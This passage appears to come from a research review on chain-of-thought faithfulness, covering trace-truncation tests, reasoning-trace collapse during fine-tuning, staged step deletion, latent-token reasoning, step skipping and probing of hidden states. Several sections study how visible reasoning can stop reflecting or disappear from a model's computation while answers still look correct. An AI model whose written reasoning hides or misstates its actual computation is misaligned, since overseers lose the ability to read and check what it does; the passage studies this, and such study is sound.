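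One of their examples concerns a 16-year-old girl who fell on her hand and has a painful wrist but a normal X-ray. A version of GPT-3.5 trained on MedQA wrote a four-step trace. The first step only lists her symptoms and test results, the second mentions a suspected fracture, and the fourth gives the treatment. When the trace was cut off after the first step, the model still chose the same treatment, a cast and another X-ray in two weeks. It also gave the same answer when dots or a paraphrase replaced the other steps. By the i/N measure, a quarter of this trace is faithful.

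Fine-tuning barely changed the results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's match rate was already fairly stable however early the researchers cut the trace, which suggests that many of its steps had little effect on the answer even before fine-tuning. In Llama, training on MedQA or CosmosQA generally raised the match rate in the early-answer and filler tests and lowered it on average in the paraphrase test. All three changes suggest a weaker link between trace and answer. However, with two of the three adapter sizes, the version trained on GSM8K with steps wrote less faithful traces for GSM8K than the versions trained without steps.

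These results are consistent with internalisation, since a model that has already worked out the answer doesn't need the rest of its trace, but they are equally consistent with recall and guesswork. The match rate compares the model's answer with its own earlier answer, so a model that is consistently wrong can score 100%. Repetition also raises the match rate, because cutting nine of ten identical steps removes no information. Some of the apparent loss of faithfulness in Llama could come from repetitive traces like those in the sample outputs.

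### Reasoning models that stop writing traces

In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) measured directly whether traces survive fine-tuning. They used four open reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B, Llama-R1-8B (a Llama model trained on traces from DeepSeek R1) and NVIDIA's Nemotron-7B. They trained each model for three passes through 2,674 chemistry questions and tested it every 100 steps on 256 questions each from chemistry, GSM8K and EvalPlus (programming problems). They ran everything twice with different random seeds and averaged the results.

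Their main measure is the valid reasoning rate, the share of responses with a complete, non-empty trace that can be separated from the answer. They classify the other responses as empty (nothing between the markers), missing (no trace) or truncated (the trace starts but never closes). They also report accuracy among valid responses alone.

Developers who train a reasoning model on data without traces have to put something where the trace would be. Twist and colleagues compared an empty reasoning block with no block. They then tried two forms of loss masking, which leaves chosen tokens in the example but removes their terms from the loss:

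−Σ mₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), with mₜ = 0 for masked tokens and 1 for the rest.

One form of loss masking excludes only the empty reasoning block from the loss, and the other also excludes the prompt, so that only the final response counts. The last alternative was distillation, in which a stronger model supplies the missing traces. GPT-5-mini received each question with its correct answer and wrote a concise summary of the reasoning for 90.1% of the examples.

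The table shows valid reasoning rates, in per cent, before and after training.

| Model and test | Before | No block | Empty block | Block masked | Only response counts | GPT-5-mini traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 81.4 | 83.0 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 98.4 | 96.3 | 60.2 | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Nemotron-7B, chemistry | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 75.4 | 82.0 | 97.9 |
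| Nemotron-7B, GSM8K | 100.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-R1-8B, chemistry | 57.4 | 0.2 | 70.9 | 61.7 | 53.7 | 98.2 |
| Llama-R1-8B, GSM8K | 93.8 | 58.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B, chemistry | 83.6 | 59.2 | 61.5 | 61.9 | 71.3 | 23.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 99.6 | 44.9 | 79.7 | 69.3 | 52.5 | 21.9 |

Qwen and Nemotron stopped writing traces for chemistry in both formats, and Llama-R1 stopped when the examples had no block. The training would still have looked successful to anyone who checked only the answers, because chemistry accuracy rose from 28.9% to 54.1% for Qwen with empty blocks, from 34.0% to 53.5% for Nemotron with no blocks, and from 32.4% to 54.5% for Llama-R1.

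With empty blocks, Qwen's valid rate in chemistry had fallen to about 10% after 400 steps, or about 1,600 examples at four per step, which is less than one pass through the data. The rate reached zero by step 700 in both runs. A lower learning rate delayed the loss of traces, but the models also learned less chemistry.

The loss of reasoning traces was generally worst on the subject of the training data. When Twist and colleagues trained Qwen on maths examples with empty blocks, it stopped writing traces for GSM8K and chemistry but still wrote far more of them for programming. After training on code, the clearest loss was in programming. The larger Qwen3-14B also stopped writing traces for chemistry.

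A model's default format did not predict which format was safer. Qwen's template inserts an empty reasoning block when there is no trace, and this format harmed Qwen more on GSM8K than leaving the block out. Llama-R1's default leaves the block out, and fine-tuning in that format removed its traces.

### What loss masking shows about the cause

The masked runs used the same chemistry questions, responses and empty blocks. The simpler version differed only in excluding the empty block's tokens from the loss. With that change, Qwen's valid rate for chemistry ended at 81.4% instead of zero.

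This is good evidence that the traces disappeared because training rewarded Qwen for closing the reasoning block at once. If Qwen had stopped writing them because it had learned to do chemistry internally, masking a few marker tokens should have made little difference, since it still trained on every answer. The result doesn't show whether the model then found another way to do the steps.

Qwen reached 42.8% accuracy in chemistry with the block masked, compared with 54.1% after ordinary training. Almost all of this gap comes from traces that never reached an answer. With the block masked, 18.2% of responses had truncated traces, and when Qwen finished a trace it was right 52.5% of the time.

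Distillation kept the valid rate above 97% on both tests for every model except Olmo. The valid rate doesn't measure trace length, since a two-line summary and a ten-page derivation both count as valid. The new examples were concise summaries, and Qwen's share of truncated responses to chemistry questions fell from 27.0% to 0.8%, so its traces may well have become shorter.

A model can also keep producing traces that no longer help it answer correctly. After fine-tuning on data with empty reasoning blocks, Llama-R1's valid rate on GSM8K rose from 93.8% to 100%, but its accuracy fell from 85.9% to 70.1%. All of the fine-tuned model's wrong answers followed a complete trace.

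### Accuracy with and without a valid trace

Overall accuracy is a weighted average of the responses with a valid trace and those without one. If v is the valid reasoning rate, a₁ the accuracy with a valid trace and a₀ the accuracy without one, then

accuracy = v × a₁ + (1 − v) × a₀.

After training with empty blocks, Qwen wrote valid traces for 60% of the GSM8K problems and got 98% of those right. Its overall accuracy was 80%. Solving for the unknown term gives

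a₀ = (0.80 − 0.60 × 0.98) / 0.40 = 0.53.

The unrounded figures give an accuracy of 51% for responses without a valid trace. This group combines empty blocks (21.7% of all responses) with truncated traces (18.2%), so its low accuracy is not good evidence of a large penalty for leaving out the trace. Responses with truncated traces almost never include an answer that a grader can use. In Olmo's results on GSM8K, where every invalid response was truncated, the valid responses account for essentially all the correct answers. If truncated responses also contributed essentially no correct answers for Qwen, then about 93% of the responses with empty blocks were correct.

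On that estimate, Qwen did nearly as well with an empty block as with a full trace. The drop in its overall accuracy, from 95.3% to 79.5%, came almost entirely from truncation, which rose from 1.6% to 18.2% of responses. The estimate is rough because it is based on about 56 responses per run.

Neither 53% nor 93% is Qwen's no-trace accuracy, because the model itself determined which questions got a trace. Suppose a test has 60 easy questions and 40 hard ones, and a model gets 98% of the easy ones and 53% of the hard ones right whether or not it writes a trace. If it writes traces only for the easy ones, the formula gives the same numbers as Qwen's, even though the traces made no difference to accuracy.

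That extreme version can't be true of Qwen, which got only 4.7% of the same 256 questions wrong before training. Even if all of those were among the 40% that later lacked a valid trace, Qwen had originally solved at least 88% of that group. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain a fall to 51%, though truncation can explain it. The 93% is less certain, because Qwen may have left the block empty mainly on easy questions. Its selection of questions was not random. Over the last 400 training steps, Twist and colleagues followed the questions that Qwen answered correctly with a valid trace, and about 147 of the final 152 had been in that group at the start of the period. To measure accuracy without a trace, researchers would have to prevent the trace on every question.

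The chemistry results partly avoid this problem, because in each condition a model either almost always wrote a trace or almost always left it out. Qwen scored 54.1% when every response had an empty block and 50.8% after distillation, when almost every response had a trace. Llama-R1 scored 54.5% with no trace and 55.3% with one. Each score has a margin of error of about 7 points, so neither difference means much. The separate trace seems to have helped little on these questions.

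### Reasoning in the visible reply

A model with a valid rate of zero may still have written reasoning in its reply. Each response in the chemistry data was an explanation followed by the final answer, so the training removed the marked trace while rewarding the model for explaining itself in the reply. Twist and colleagues examined only the marked block, so we can't tell from their figures whether the model moved its steps into the reply or stopped writing them.

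For Qwen on GSM8K, relocation is much more likely than internalisation. The model probably left its reasoning block empty and did the calculations in its reply. Tang's Qwen model, which is nine times larger, solved fewer than half of the GSM8K problems when asked for just the answer, so it is hard to believe that an 8-billion-parameter model could solve 93% of even the easier ones without writing out any steps.

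In chemistry, both explanations remain possible. Some questions may require only recalling a fact, and for the rest, the model could work through the steps in the explanation it gives in its reply. Training on the same questions with the explanations removed would help distinguish the two. If accuracy stayed at 54% when replies contained only the answer, that would rule out the steps having moved into the reply, but it would not rule out recall.

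After training, Qwen wrote out its reasoning less often, but the traces it did write were about as good as before. GPT-5-mini checked 100 valid GSM8K traces from before training and 100 from after, without seeing the final answers, and judged 94% of the earlier traces and 92% of the later ones correct.

### Olmo and the traces that never close

Olmo's traces broke off rather than becoming empty or going missing. Its template inserts the marker that opens a reasoning block, so every response starts inside one, and the model has to close the block before it can give a separate answer.

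Some traces ran to the limit of about 32,000 tokens. After training without blocks, 41.8% of Olmo's chemistry responses in one run were truncated, nearly all because they had reached the limit. On GSM8K, 55.1% were truncated but only 0.4% reached the limit. In nearly all the other truncated GSM8K responses, the model ended its output without closing the block. A higher limit might allow some of the chemistry responses to finish, but it would not help the GSM8K responses that ended before reaching it.

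The format may be partly responsible. An example without a block trains the model to write an explanation and an answer and then stop. If the template has already opened a block, a model that does this will leave a finished solution inside an unclosed trace, and the grader will find no answer. This would explain why empty blocks, which contain a closing marker, did less damage to Olmo on GSM8K.

Missing closing markers don't explain the results of distillation, because the traces from GPT-5-mini all had them. Olmo's valid rate on GSM8K still fell to 21.9%, and none of the truncated responses in the run the team examined had reached the length limit. Twist and colleagues suggest that the supervised training may have interacted badly with Olmo's earlier reinforcement learning, but they didn't test this. They also note that a truncated trace may contain sound reasoning. When Olmo did finish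 a trace after distillation, it was right 96.4% of the time.

A drop in valid traces can thus come from output that is too long or too short. Even before any chemistry training, 27.0% of Qwen's chemistry responses had truncated traces. An average trace length that combined these responses with the empty ones would not represent either group.

### Training on long traces

The same loss can lengthen a model's reasoning if the examples contain long traces. Do, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Originated Reasoning Data Improves Long-Context Reasoning Ability of Large Language Models*, built a dataset of questions about collections of documents, with reasoning traces for the answers. The traces range from 500 to 10,000 tokens, with a median of 1,480, and 88.4% of the questions need at least three reasoning steps. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and the instruction-tuned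 Qwen3-4B on only 922 of these examples.

GPT-OSS's average accuracy on five tests rose from 36.9% to 43.1% at its low reasoning setting and from 47.8% to 53.1% at its high setting. Qwen's rose from 33.1% to 36.5%. Do and colleagues note that the gains came with "a cost of overthinking", meaning more reasoning than a problem needs.

In one of their examples, the question is in which year the World Health Organization recorded the most measles cases worldwide. The original GPT-OSS compared three years and answered 2019, with 869,770 cases. The fine-tuned version listed totals for six years between 1980 and 2020 and correctly answered 1980, with 3,852,242 cases. The extra text helped here because the original model had left out the 1980 figure.

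The Llama models in Sun's comparison fit this pattern. Both tuned versions had learned from example responses, but the one trained on traces from DeepSeek R1 wrote more steps on average than the instruct version.

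## Experiments that train models to skip or merge steps

Several teams have trained models to leave out steps that they used to write. Models learn to write less quite easily, but training them to compute the missing steps internally is much harder. The successful runs used hundreds of thousands of examples of one kind of problem, and accuracy usually stayed below that of written reasoning. Ordinary instruction tuning does not train models to compute steps internally, so if it moves reasoning inside a model, it does so as a side effect.

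### Distilling a teacher's internal states

In 2023, Deng and colleagues tried to reproduce what happens inside a model while it writes out its working. They first trained a teacher model to solve problems with written steps. If the teacher has L layers and writes T tokens of working, it produces L × T hidden states, one vector for each layer at each token. The researchers kept one vector per layer and moved further along the trace with each layer. The vector for layer l came from token

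t = min(⌊1 + Δ(l − 1)⌋, T),

where Δ sets the spacing. With 12 layers and a spacing of 4, this picks tokens 1, 5, 9 and so on up to 45, which nearly covers the typical 47-token trace for multiplying two four-digit numbers.

The researchers first trained a student model to produce the answer from the question and the teacher's vectors. They then trained a second network, the emulator, to predict those vectors from the question alone. Finally, they joined the emulator to the student and trained the pair to give correct answers. The finished system writes no steps and doesn't need the teacher.

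The final stage, joint training, raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on grade-school maths validation problems from 9.4% to 21.9%. When the emulator stayed fixed, accuracy reached only 13.0%. Before joint training, the researchers could translate the emulator's predictions into words that resembled the teacher's steps. Afterwards the translations no longer made sense, so the system may have developed a different method. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show that it computes the same intermediate values as the teacher.

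Word problems can be solved with more than one sequence of steps, whereas the multiplication data had only one sequence for each problem. To add 30 and 25, a teacher might write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30, and an emulator that minimises its average error will predict something halfway between the two, which matches neither. When Deng and colleagues let the emulator choose among several predictions, GPT-2 Small's validation accuracy on word problems rose from 11.2% to 20.2%.

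### Deleting the written steps in stages

A year later, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, replaced the teacher and emulator with a simpler procedure. They trained a model to write its full working, deleted a few tokens from the start of every example trace, trained it again, and repeated this until only the answer remained. For 12 × 34, the partial products are 48 and 360. The model writes digits in reverse order, so its full output is "8 4 + 0 6 3" followed by the answer, "8 0 4". The first deletion removes the 8, the next removes the 4, and so on. If s tokens are gone from a trace of m tokens, the loss is

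−log P(y, zₛ₊₁ … zₘ | x),

where x is the question, z the working and y the answer. In most runs s grew by eight with each pass through the data.

The table shows the percentage of multiplication problems that GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers, answered correctly under each kind of training.

| Training | 4 digits × 4 | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
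| Distilled hidden states | 97 | 10 | not tested | not tested |
| Steps deleted in stages | 100 | 95 | 95 | 99 |
| Written steps | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The distillation method failed on five-digit numbers with GPT-2 Small but reached 96% with GPT-2 Medium, which has twice as many layers. This fits the idea that a model needs layers to compute the steps it doesn't write. Deleting steps in stages worked with only 12 layers, perhaps because the model could spread the early work over all the tokens of the question. When Deng and colleagues deleted steps from the end of the trace instead, the results were much worse. They suspect that the last steps depend on the earlier ones and have only a few token positions left in which to be computed.

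The model can't have reached 99% accuracy on nine-digit numbers by memorizing answers, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs of such numbers and it trained on 808,000 examples. It must have learned a way to calculate, though not necessarily the method in the deleted steps. The format also helped somewhat, because the model writes the answer's digits (up to 18) one at a time, starting with the easiest, and gets a new forward pass for each. The answer to a word problem is usually a single short number, so the model has to do nearly all of the work before writing it.

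The training was fragile. In one seven-digit run, accuracy fell to zero before it recovered. It did not fully recover when the researchers deleted 16 tokens per pass instead of eight, or when they left out either of two measures meant to make each change less abrupt. One measure was to occasionally delete extra tokens early, and the other was to reset the optimiser, which adjusts the model's weights. Of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed, one succeeded and the other failed. With 11-digit numbers, GPT-2 Small still needed some of its written working, but it solved more than 70% of problems with part of the trace deleted, at four times the speed of full written working.

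### Word problems and the remaining gap

Results on GSM8K were weaker, even though both methods trained on about 378,000 problems, most of which GPT-4 had generated. To compare models, it helps to calculate how much of the benefit of written steps a model keeps after it stops writing them:

share kept = (accuracy after deletion − answer-only accuracy) / (written-step accuracy − answer-only accuracy).

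| Model | Answers only | Distilled states | Steps deleted in stages | Written steps | Share kept after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13% | 20% | 30% | 41% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 22% | 35% | 44% | 67% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | not tested | 31% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | not tested | 51% | 68% | 43% |

Without written steps, Mistral did better than GPT-4, which scored 44% when prompted to answer directly. But Phi-3 gained almost nothing over answer-only training. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, reran the deletion method on two models. GPT-2 reached 30.1%, in line with the original result. Llama 3.2 1B reached only 19.0%, which is worse than the 28.8% it scored after answer-only training and far below its 58.4% with written steps. Wei and colleagues cite earlier reports that this kind of staged training makes larger models forget what they knew,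 but Mistral is larger still and gained 13 points. The method's success seems to depend on the particular model and settings.

Ordinary instruction tuning gives a model less help in learning to do the steps internally. Deng's models were trained on one skill, with intermediate steps that were gradually removed. A dataset of bare answers covers many tasks and includes no steps. The closest comparison in these experiments is answer-only training, where GPT-2 Small solved 1% of five-digit multiplications after the same number of examples. Twist's Qwen model lost most of its chemistry traces after a tiny fraction of that number.

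Answer-only training can still succeed. Deng and colleagues cite MathGLM, a two-billion-parameter model that reached 90% accuracy on five-digit multiplication without writing any steps, after training on 50 million arithmetic examples. They also cite a GPT-2 Small model that learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits from a mixture of shorter and longer problems. An instruction-tuned model might therefore learn to do a very common calculation internally but still need to write out a rarer one.

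### Extra passes without words

More recent methods let a model run several extra forward passes before it answers. In each one, the model's last hidden state becomes its next input, instead of a word. Researchers call these inputs latent tokens. They allow longer sequences of operations than a single pass, but a reader sees only the answer. One method, Coconut, replaces written steps with latent tokens one by one. Another, CODI, trains a model so that its hidden states after the latent tokens match those after written steps.

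Wei and colleagues found that Coconut could collapse when they added more latent tokens. In one run with five latent steps, accuracy dropped to 12.5%. The hidden states had become almost identical, with an average distance of 4.2 between them, compared with 28.3 in a successful run. They mostly encoded numbers and held little information about whether to add, subtract, multiply or divide. To prevent this, SIM-CoT adds a second network, used only in training, that reconstructs each written step from the corresponding latent state.

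| Model | Answers only | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | Written steps | Share kept with SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 58.4% | 92% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3% | 60.8% | 62.3% | 71.5% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.5% | 61.1% | 64.1% | 71.7% | 76% |

These GSM8K scores are much closer than Deng's to the scores with written reasoning. GPT-2 with Coconut and SIM-CoT scored 44.8%, slightly above its 42.7% with written steps. The skill also carried over to some other tests. On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 79.4% with latent tokens and 73.1% with written steps.

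The comparison favors the latent method, though, because the written traces contained only equations. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a similar model, scored about 80% on GSM8K when Lobo and colleagues asked it for numbered steps in words. Latent tokens also require a change in how the model runs. An ordinary chat model has to choose a visible token after every pass, so instruction tuning alone can't give it the ability to use latent tokens.

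### Solving problems in fewer steps

A less drastic approach is to shorten the trace without removing it. In *Can Language Models Learn to Skip Steps?*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) on three artificial tasks: rearranging equations written in unfamiliar symbols, adding numbers digit by digit, and following a list of turns to find the final direction.

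The researchers began with a few thousand full solutions per task and added an instruction such as "Solve it in 4 steps" to each question. Once a model could follow these instructions, they asked it to solve the training problems in one or two fewer steps. They kept the shorter solutions that reached the right answer, mixed them with the full ones, and trained the model again. After each round, they also trained a separate model on the mixture, without stating a number of steps in the questions, to see whether it would skip steps on its own.

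On the equations, Llama followed the requested number of steps almost perfectly from the start, but only 8.1% of its answers were right with one step fewer, and 2.8% with two fewer. After several rounds of training, more than 90% of its shortened solutions were correct. On the other two tasks, it ignored requests for fewer steps until the researchers added some shortened examples. In the addition task, they merged two single-digit sums into one step, and in the direction task, they left out pairs of turns that cancel, such as right then left. A model that merges two sums has to do more work in one step, but it can skip a cancelling pair without any hidden calculation.

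After five rounds, every model still solved more than 99% of problems of the kind it had trained on. The table compares models trained only on full solutions with those trained on the final mixture. The hardest problems were much longer than any in the training data.

| Model and task | Steps on familiar problems, full | Steps, mixture | Accuracy on hardest problems, full | Accuracy, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
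| Llama 2, equations | 3.19 | 2.43 | 7.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 2, addition | 2.86 | 1.46 | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| Llama 2, directions | 7.01 | 6.45 | 42.0% | 51.8% |
| Phi-3-mini, equations | 3.19 | 2.75 | 4.1% | 11.1% |
| Phi-3-mini, addition | 2.86 | 2.08 | 5.4% | 15.0% |
| Phi-3-mini, directions | 7.01 | 6.12 | 62.7% | 73.9% |

Shorter traces did no harm here and sometimes helped. Extra passes through the full solutions did not bring the same benefit. On the direction task, a model with a similar amount of training on full solutions got 34.8% of the hardest problems right, compared with 56.2% for one trained on the mixture. But most scores on the hardest problems remained very low and varied a lot between runs. Phi-3-mini's 62.7%, for example, is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 18 points.

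When Liu and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini only on shortened equations, without the full solutions, it wrote even fewer steps, and its accuracy on the hardest problems fell from 11.1% to 7.9%. They suggest that a model trained this way may rely on shortcuts.

A trace can also become too short when the model hasn't been trained to skip steps. The hardest addition problems used two numbers of four to seven digits, which take at least four single-digit steps to add. Llama trained only on full solutions wrote an average of 3.7 steps on these problems and got none right. It omitted necessary steps without doing them internally.

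To test whether skipping transfers between tasks, Liu and colleagues trained Phi-3-mini on shortened solutions for two tasks and only full ones for the third. They conclude that the ability transfers, because accuracy on moderately harder problems rose by about 12 points when the third task was equations or addition. However, the model barely shortened its solutions to the third task, so there is little sign that skipping itself carried over. On familiar problems, the average number of steps went from 2.65 to 2.71 in equations and from 7.01 to 6.98 in directions. It fell from 2.86 to 2.59 in addition, but accuracy there also fell, from 100% to 95.7%. These runs also had more training data than the comparison run, which may explain some of the accuracy gains.

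### Merged steps need more data

Matsutani and colleagues tested more systematically what happens when training traces contain merged steps. Their problems describe quantities in words, such as "the number of harps equals the number of cats times 2". The sentences come in random order with irrelevant quantities mixed in, and the model has to follow the chain to the quantity in the question. All arithmetic is modulo 23 to keep the numbers small in a long chain, so the model keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23 (12 × 2 is 24, which becomes 1).

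One of their problems starts with 1 and applies eight operations: ×3, ×4, ×2, −1, ×2, ×3, −1 and −4. The answer is 18. With a granularity g of 4, so that each written step covers four operations, the composed trace is

1×3×4×2−1 = 0; 0×2×3−1−4 = 18.

The trace that shows only the last operation of each group is

1−1 = 0; 22−4 = 18.

The second version hides six of the eight operations, and a reader can't tell where the 22 came from.

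The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion on up to 768,000 problems of 8, 16 and 24 operations. They tested them on problems of 32 to 104 operations, in increments of 8, with 336 problems of each length. Models of every size needed more training to reach the same accuracy when the groups were larger.

Larger groups of operations leave the model with more to learn from each written step. In the printed examples, every operation adds, subtracts or multiplies by a number from 1 to 4, so there are 12 possible operations. With 23 possible starting values, a step that covers one operation has at most 23 × 12 = 276 cases. A step that covers two has at most 23 × 12² = 3,312, and one that covers four has at most 23 × 12⁴ = 476,928. These counts are only a rough guide to how much more the model has to learn, because it can learn general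 rules instead of separate cases, and many cases give the same result.

With enough training, merged traces can work well. On problems with 64 operations, models with 3 billion parameters scored between 96% and 100% with all three formats. At 96 operations, Qwen scored 94.5% with explicit steps, 92.3% with composed steps and 87.6% with last-operation traces. Llama scored 79.1%, 90.5% and 81.6% respectively, so merging helped it on the longest problems, possibly because a shorter trace has fewer places to go wrong. The published scores don't include a value for g, so we can't tell from them how far this success extends to larger groups.

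The variety of the training problems also mattered. The researchers compared one pass through 384,000 problems with 64 passes through 6,000, which takes the same amount of computation. Using the smaller, repeated set instead of the larger one hurt both merged formats more than it hurt explicit traces. Compared with a single pass through the 6,000 problems, repetition improved models trained on composed steps and harmed those trained on last-operation traces. The harmed models often still did well at the lengths they had trained on but got worse on longer problems. Matsutani and colleagues suggest that these models had memorised examples or become tied to certain lengths. A composed trace includes the operations, so a model that sees it many times can still learn how they produce the result. This is relevant to fine-tuning on small datasets, which often involves several passes.

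The order of the steps also mattered. Models could learn to work backwards from the last operation, though this took more data. Models trained to solve separate parts and combine them later failed on longer problems. The researchers suggest that this order requires a model to track more intermediate values at once.

### The same test on real mathematics

To see whether the pattern holds outside artificial arithmetic, Matsutani and colleagues took 5,586 of the harder problems from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They had another language model, Qwen3.5-Flash, shorten the solutions to about a third to a sixth of their original length, either by merging neighbouring steps or by leaving out routine algebra and obvious deductions. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each set of shortened solutions and tested it on GSM8K, MATH500 and the competition problems in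 AMC23.

Both shortened versions needed more training than the original solutions to reach the same average accuracy. This agrees with the result on the artificial task, but it's weaker evidence. The researchers measured accuracy after half a pass, one pass and two passes, so the last measurement reflects repeated problems, not new data. The instructions for the two rewrites were also very similar, with the same target length, and real solutions don't divide neatly into groups of two or four operations. The experiment supports the claim that a model learns less from each compressed solution, but it provides little evidence about which kind of compression is better.

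### Splitting a merged step

A model that has only seen merged steps may not learn to do a single operation separately. Matsutani and colleagues tested this with models trained on pairs of operations. After supervised training, the models solved long problems with an even number of operations, but scored about 4%, close to chance, on long problems with an odd number, such as 25, which leaves one operation unpaired.

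The researchers then used RLVR on problems with 9, 11, 13 and 15 operations, without showing the models any examples of single steps. Accuracy rose well above chance on problems with an odd number of operations from 25 to 103. Responses became much longer as the reward began to improve, then shortened again. Their length didn't rise and fall this way when the researchers used problems with an even number of operations. The researchers think the models first split the pairs into single operations, then went back to pairs and kept a single operation only for the remainder. If so, measuring trace length halfway through training would lead to a very different conclusion from measuring it at the end.

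Sample outputs show two ways of handling the remainder. On a problem with 25 operations, Qwen wrote 12 pairs and finished with 10 + 2 = 12. Llama wrote 10 × 1 + 2 = 12, which keeps the two-operation format by adding a multiplication by 1. Llama got the right answer without writing a shorter step, so "splitting" describes Qwen's output better than Llama's.

RLVR never improved the reward when the supervised examples contained only answers. It can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes earns a reward, and a model that guesses one of 23 numbers is occasionally right by chance, which leaves no useful behaviour to strengthen. The other models produced working that RLVR could strengthen, even when it was compressed. If instruction tuning leaves a model giving bare answers to long problems, the model may need new examples of written working before reinforcement learning can help.

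## Evidence from inside the model on whether unwritten steps are computed

A correct answer without written steps doesn't show how the model reached it, so researchers have examined models' hidden states. They found the unwritten intermediate results in some models and signs of a shortcut that makes those results unnecessary in others. The results depended on the problem, the model's training and where in the network they looked.

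### Reading and changing hidden states

A linear probe, the kind of classifier that Sun's team trained, can also read an intermediate result from a hidden state h. It gives each possible value v a score,

score(v) = w(v) · h + b(v),

and picks the value with the highest score. In the earlier problem that starts with 3, adds 5, doubles the result, subtracts 4 and triples it, the second result is 16. Researchers would train a probe on many problems of this kind and then check whether it could read the second result in new ones.

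If a probe can predict an unwritten intermediate result from the model's hidden state, the state contains that information, but the model may not use it. The probe may also do part of the calculation itself. For example, if the problems differ only in their starting number x and the second result is always 2x + 10, a probe that finds x can learn to convert it. Varying the operations as well makes this much harder. A probe can also fail when the model did compute the value, because the model may store it in a form that a linear probe can't read, or at a token that nobody examined.

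Activation patching tests whether a model uses a hidden state. Researchers run the model on an original problem and on a slightly altered one, and save the states from both runs. They then repeat the original run with one state replaced by its counterpart from the altered run. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, measure the effect as

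(original score − patched score) / original score,

where the score is the one the model gives the correct answer before it converts scores into probabilities. If the starting number in the example changes from 3 to 4, the second result becomes 18 and the answer 42. A patch that moves the model's answer from 36 towards 42 shows that the replaced state matters. It doesn't show whether that state held the second result or just the starting number. To separate the two, researchers can change the earlier numbers while keeping the intermediate result the same.

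### A prompted model and its middle results

Yu (2024), in *LLMs Do Not Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning*, trained probes on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a tuned model with 80 layers. One of the problems is E = 8; D = E − 5; C = D + 2; B = C + 5; A = B − 1, so the values from E to A are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9. The prompt asks for A and tells the model to answer directly. Yu generated 2,000 problems with different numbers and trained a separate probe for each of the five values in each group of four layers. Every probe read the last token of the prompt.

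In five-step problems, the probes could read the first result, which the problem states, and the last, which is the answer. They could read the second to some extent but hardly ever the third or fourth. The model still got 54% of these problems right. Yu concluded that it had skipped the middle steps and answered using experience from its training.

Yu then changed how the problems looked without changing the steps. One version listed the equations in reverse order, and another divided every number by 10.

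| Version of the problem | 3 steps, direct answer | 5 steps, direct answer | 3 or 5 steps, written working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.0% | 54.0% | 100% |
| Equations reversed | 70.6% | 13.7% | 100% |
| Numbers divided by 10 | 69.9% | 37.3% | 100% |

Both changes made direct answers less accurate but did not affect written solutions. Yu takes this as further evidence that the direct answers came from familiarity with the format.

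Alternatively, the model may work out D as soon as it reads "D = E − 5" and store the value at that point in the prompt, where a probe of the last token might miss it. This would also explain why reversing the equations hurt performance so much. In reverse order, the value of E comes last, so the model can't calculate any of the results until it has read the whole problem. Yu acknowledges that the intermediate results might exist in a form the probes couldn't detect.

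Yu narrowed the paper's conclusion in a later version and turned its title into a question. Yu had added a Mistral 7B model trained to internalise its steps. Probes showed that this model computed the intermediate results layer by layer, but had too few layers for five-step problems. The revised conclusion is that a model hardly computes the middle steps when it is only prompted to answer at once, but can compute them if it is trained to.

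### A network that calculates in order, and one that adds up the numbers

Lin and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. Each problem was a chain of up to five additions and subtractions modulo 23, such as a = 1 + 4, d = 5 − a, c = 1 + d, and the model had to give the final value without writing out any steps. When the equations were always listed in the order needed to calculate them, the model solved all test problems with up to five steps. It also solved 99% of those with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven, although its training data contained no chains that long.

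In patching experiments, the effect of changing the first number appeared at the end of the first equation in the early layers, then at the end of each later equation in deeper layers. To find out what the model's states at these positions contained, the researchers used problems such as a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d, where d is 15. They changed the first two equations so that d either stayed at 15 (a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10) or became 9 (a = 4 + 1, d = a + 4). Patching had much less effect after the second equation when d stayed the same, so the states there must have held information about d itself.

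The researchers also limited how far back each token could attend. Each equation is six tokens long, and with a six-token window the network could no longer solve the problems. Accuracy recovered quickly once the window was wide enough to include the previous result. Together these tests are strong evidence that the network calculated the steps one after another and reused each result. It learned to do this from answers alone, without seeing any written working.

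The model did so only because the order of the equations was fixed. When Lin and colleagues shuffled the equations in the training data, accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%. Accuracy also depended heavily on how many equations subtracted a variable from a number, as in 3 − a. For five-step problems in forward order, it was 92% with no such equations, 20% with one and 4% with two.

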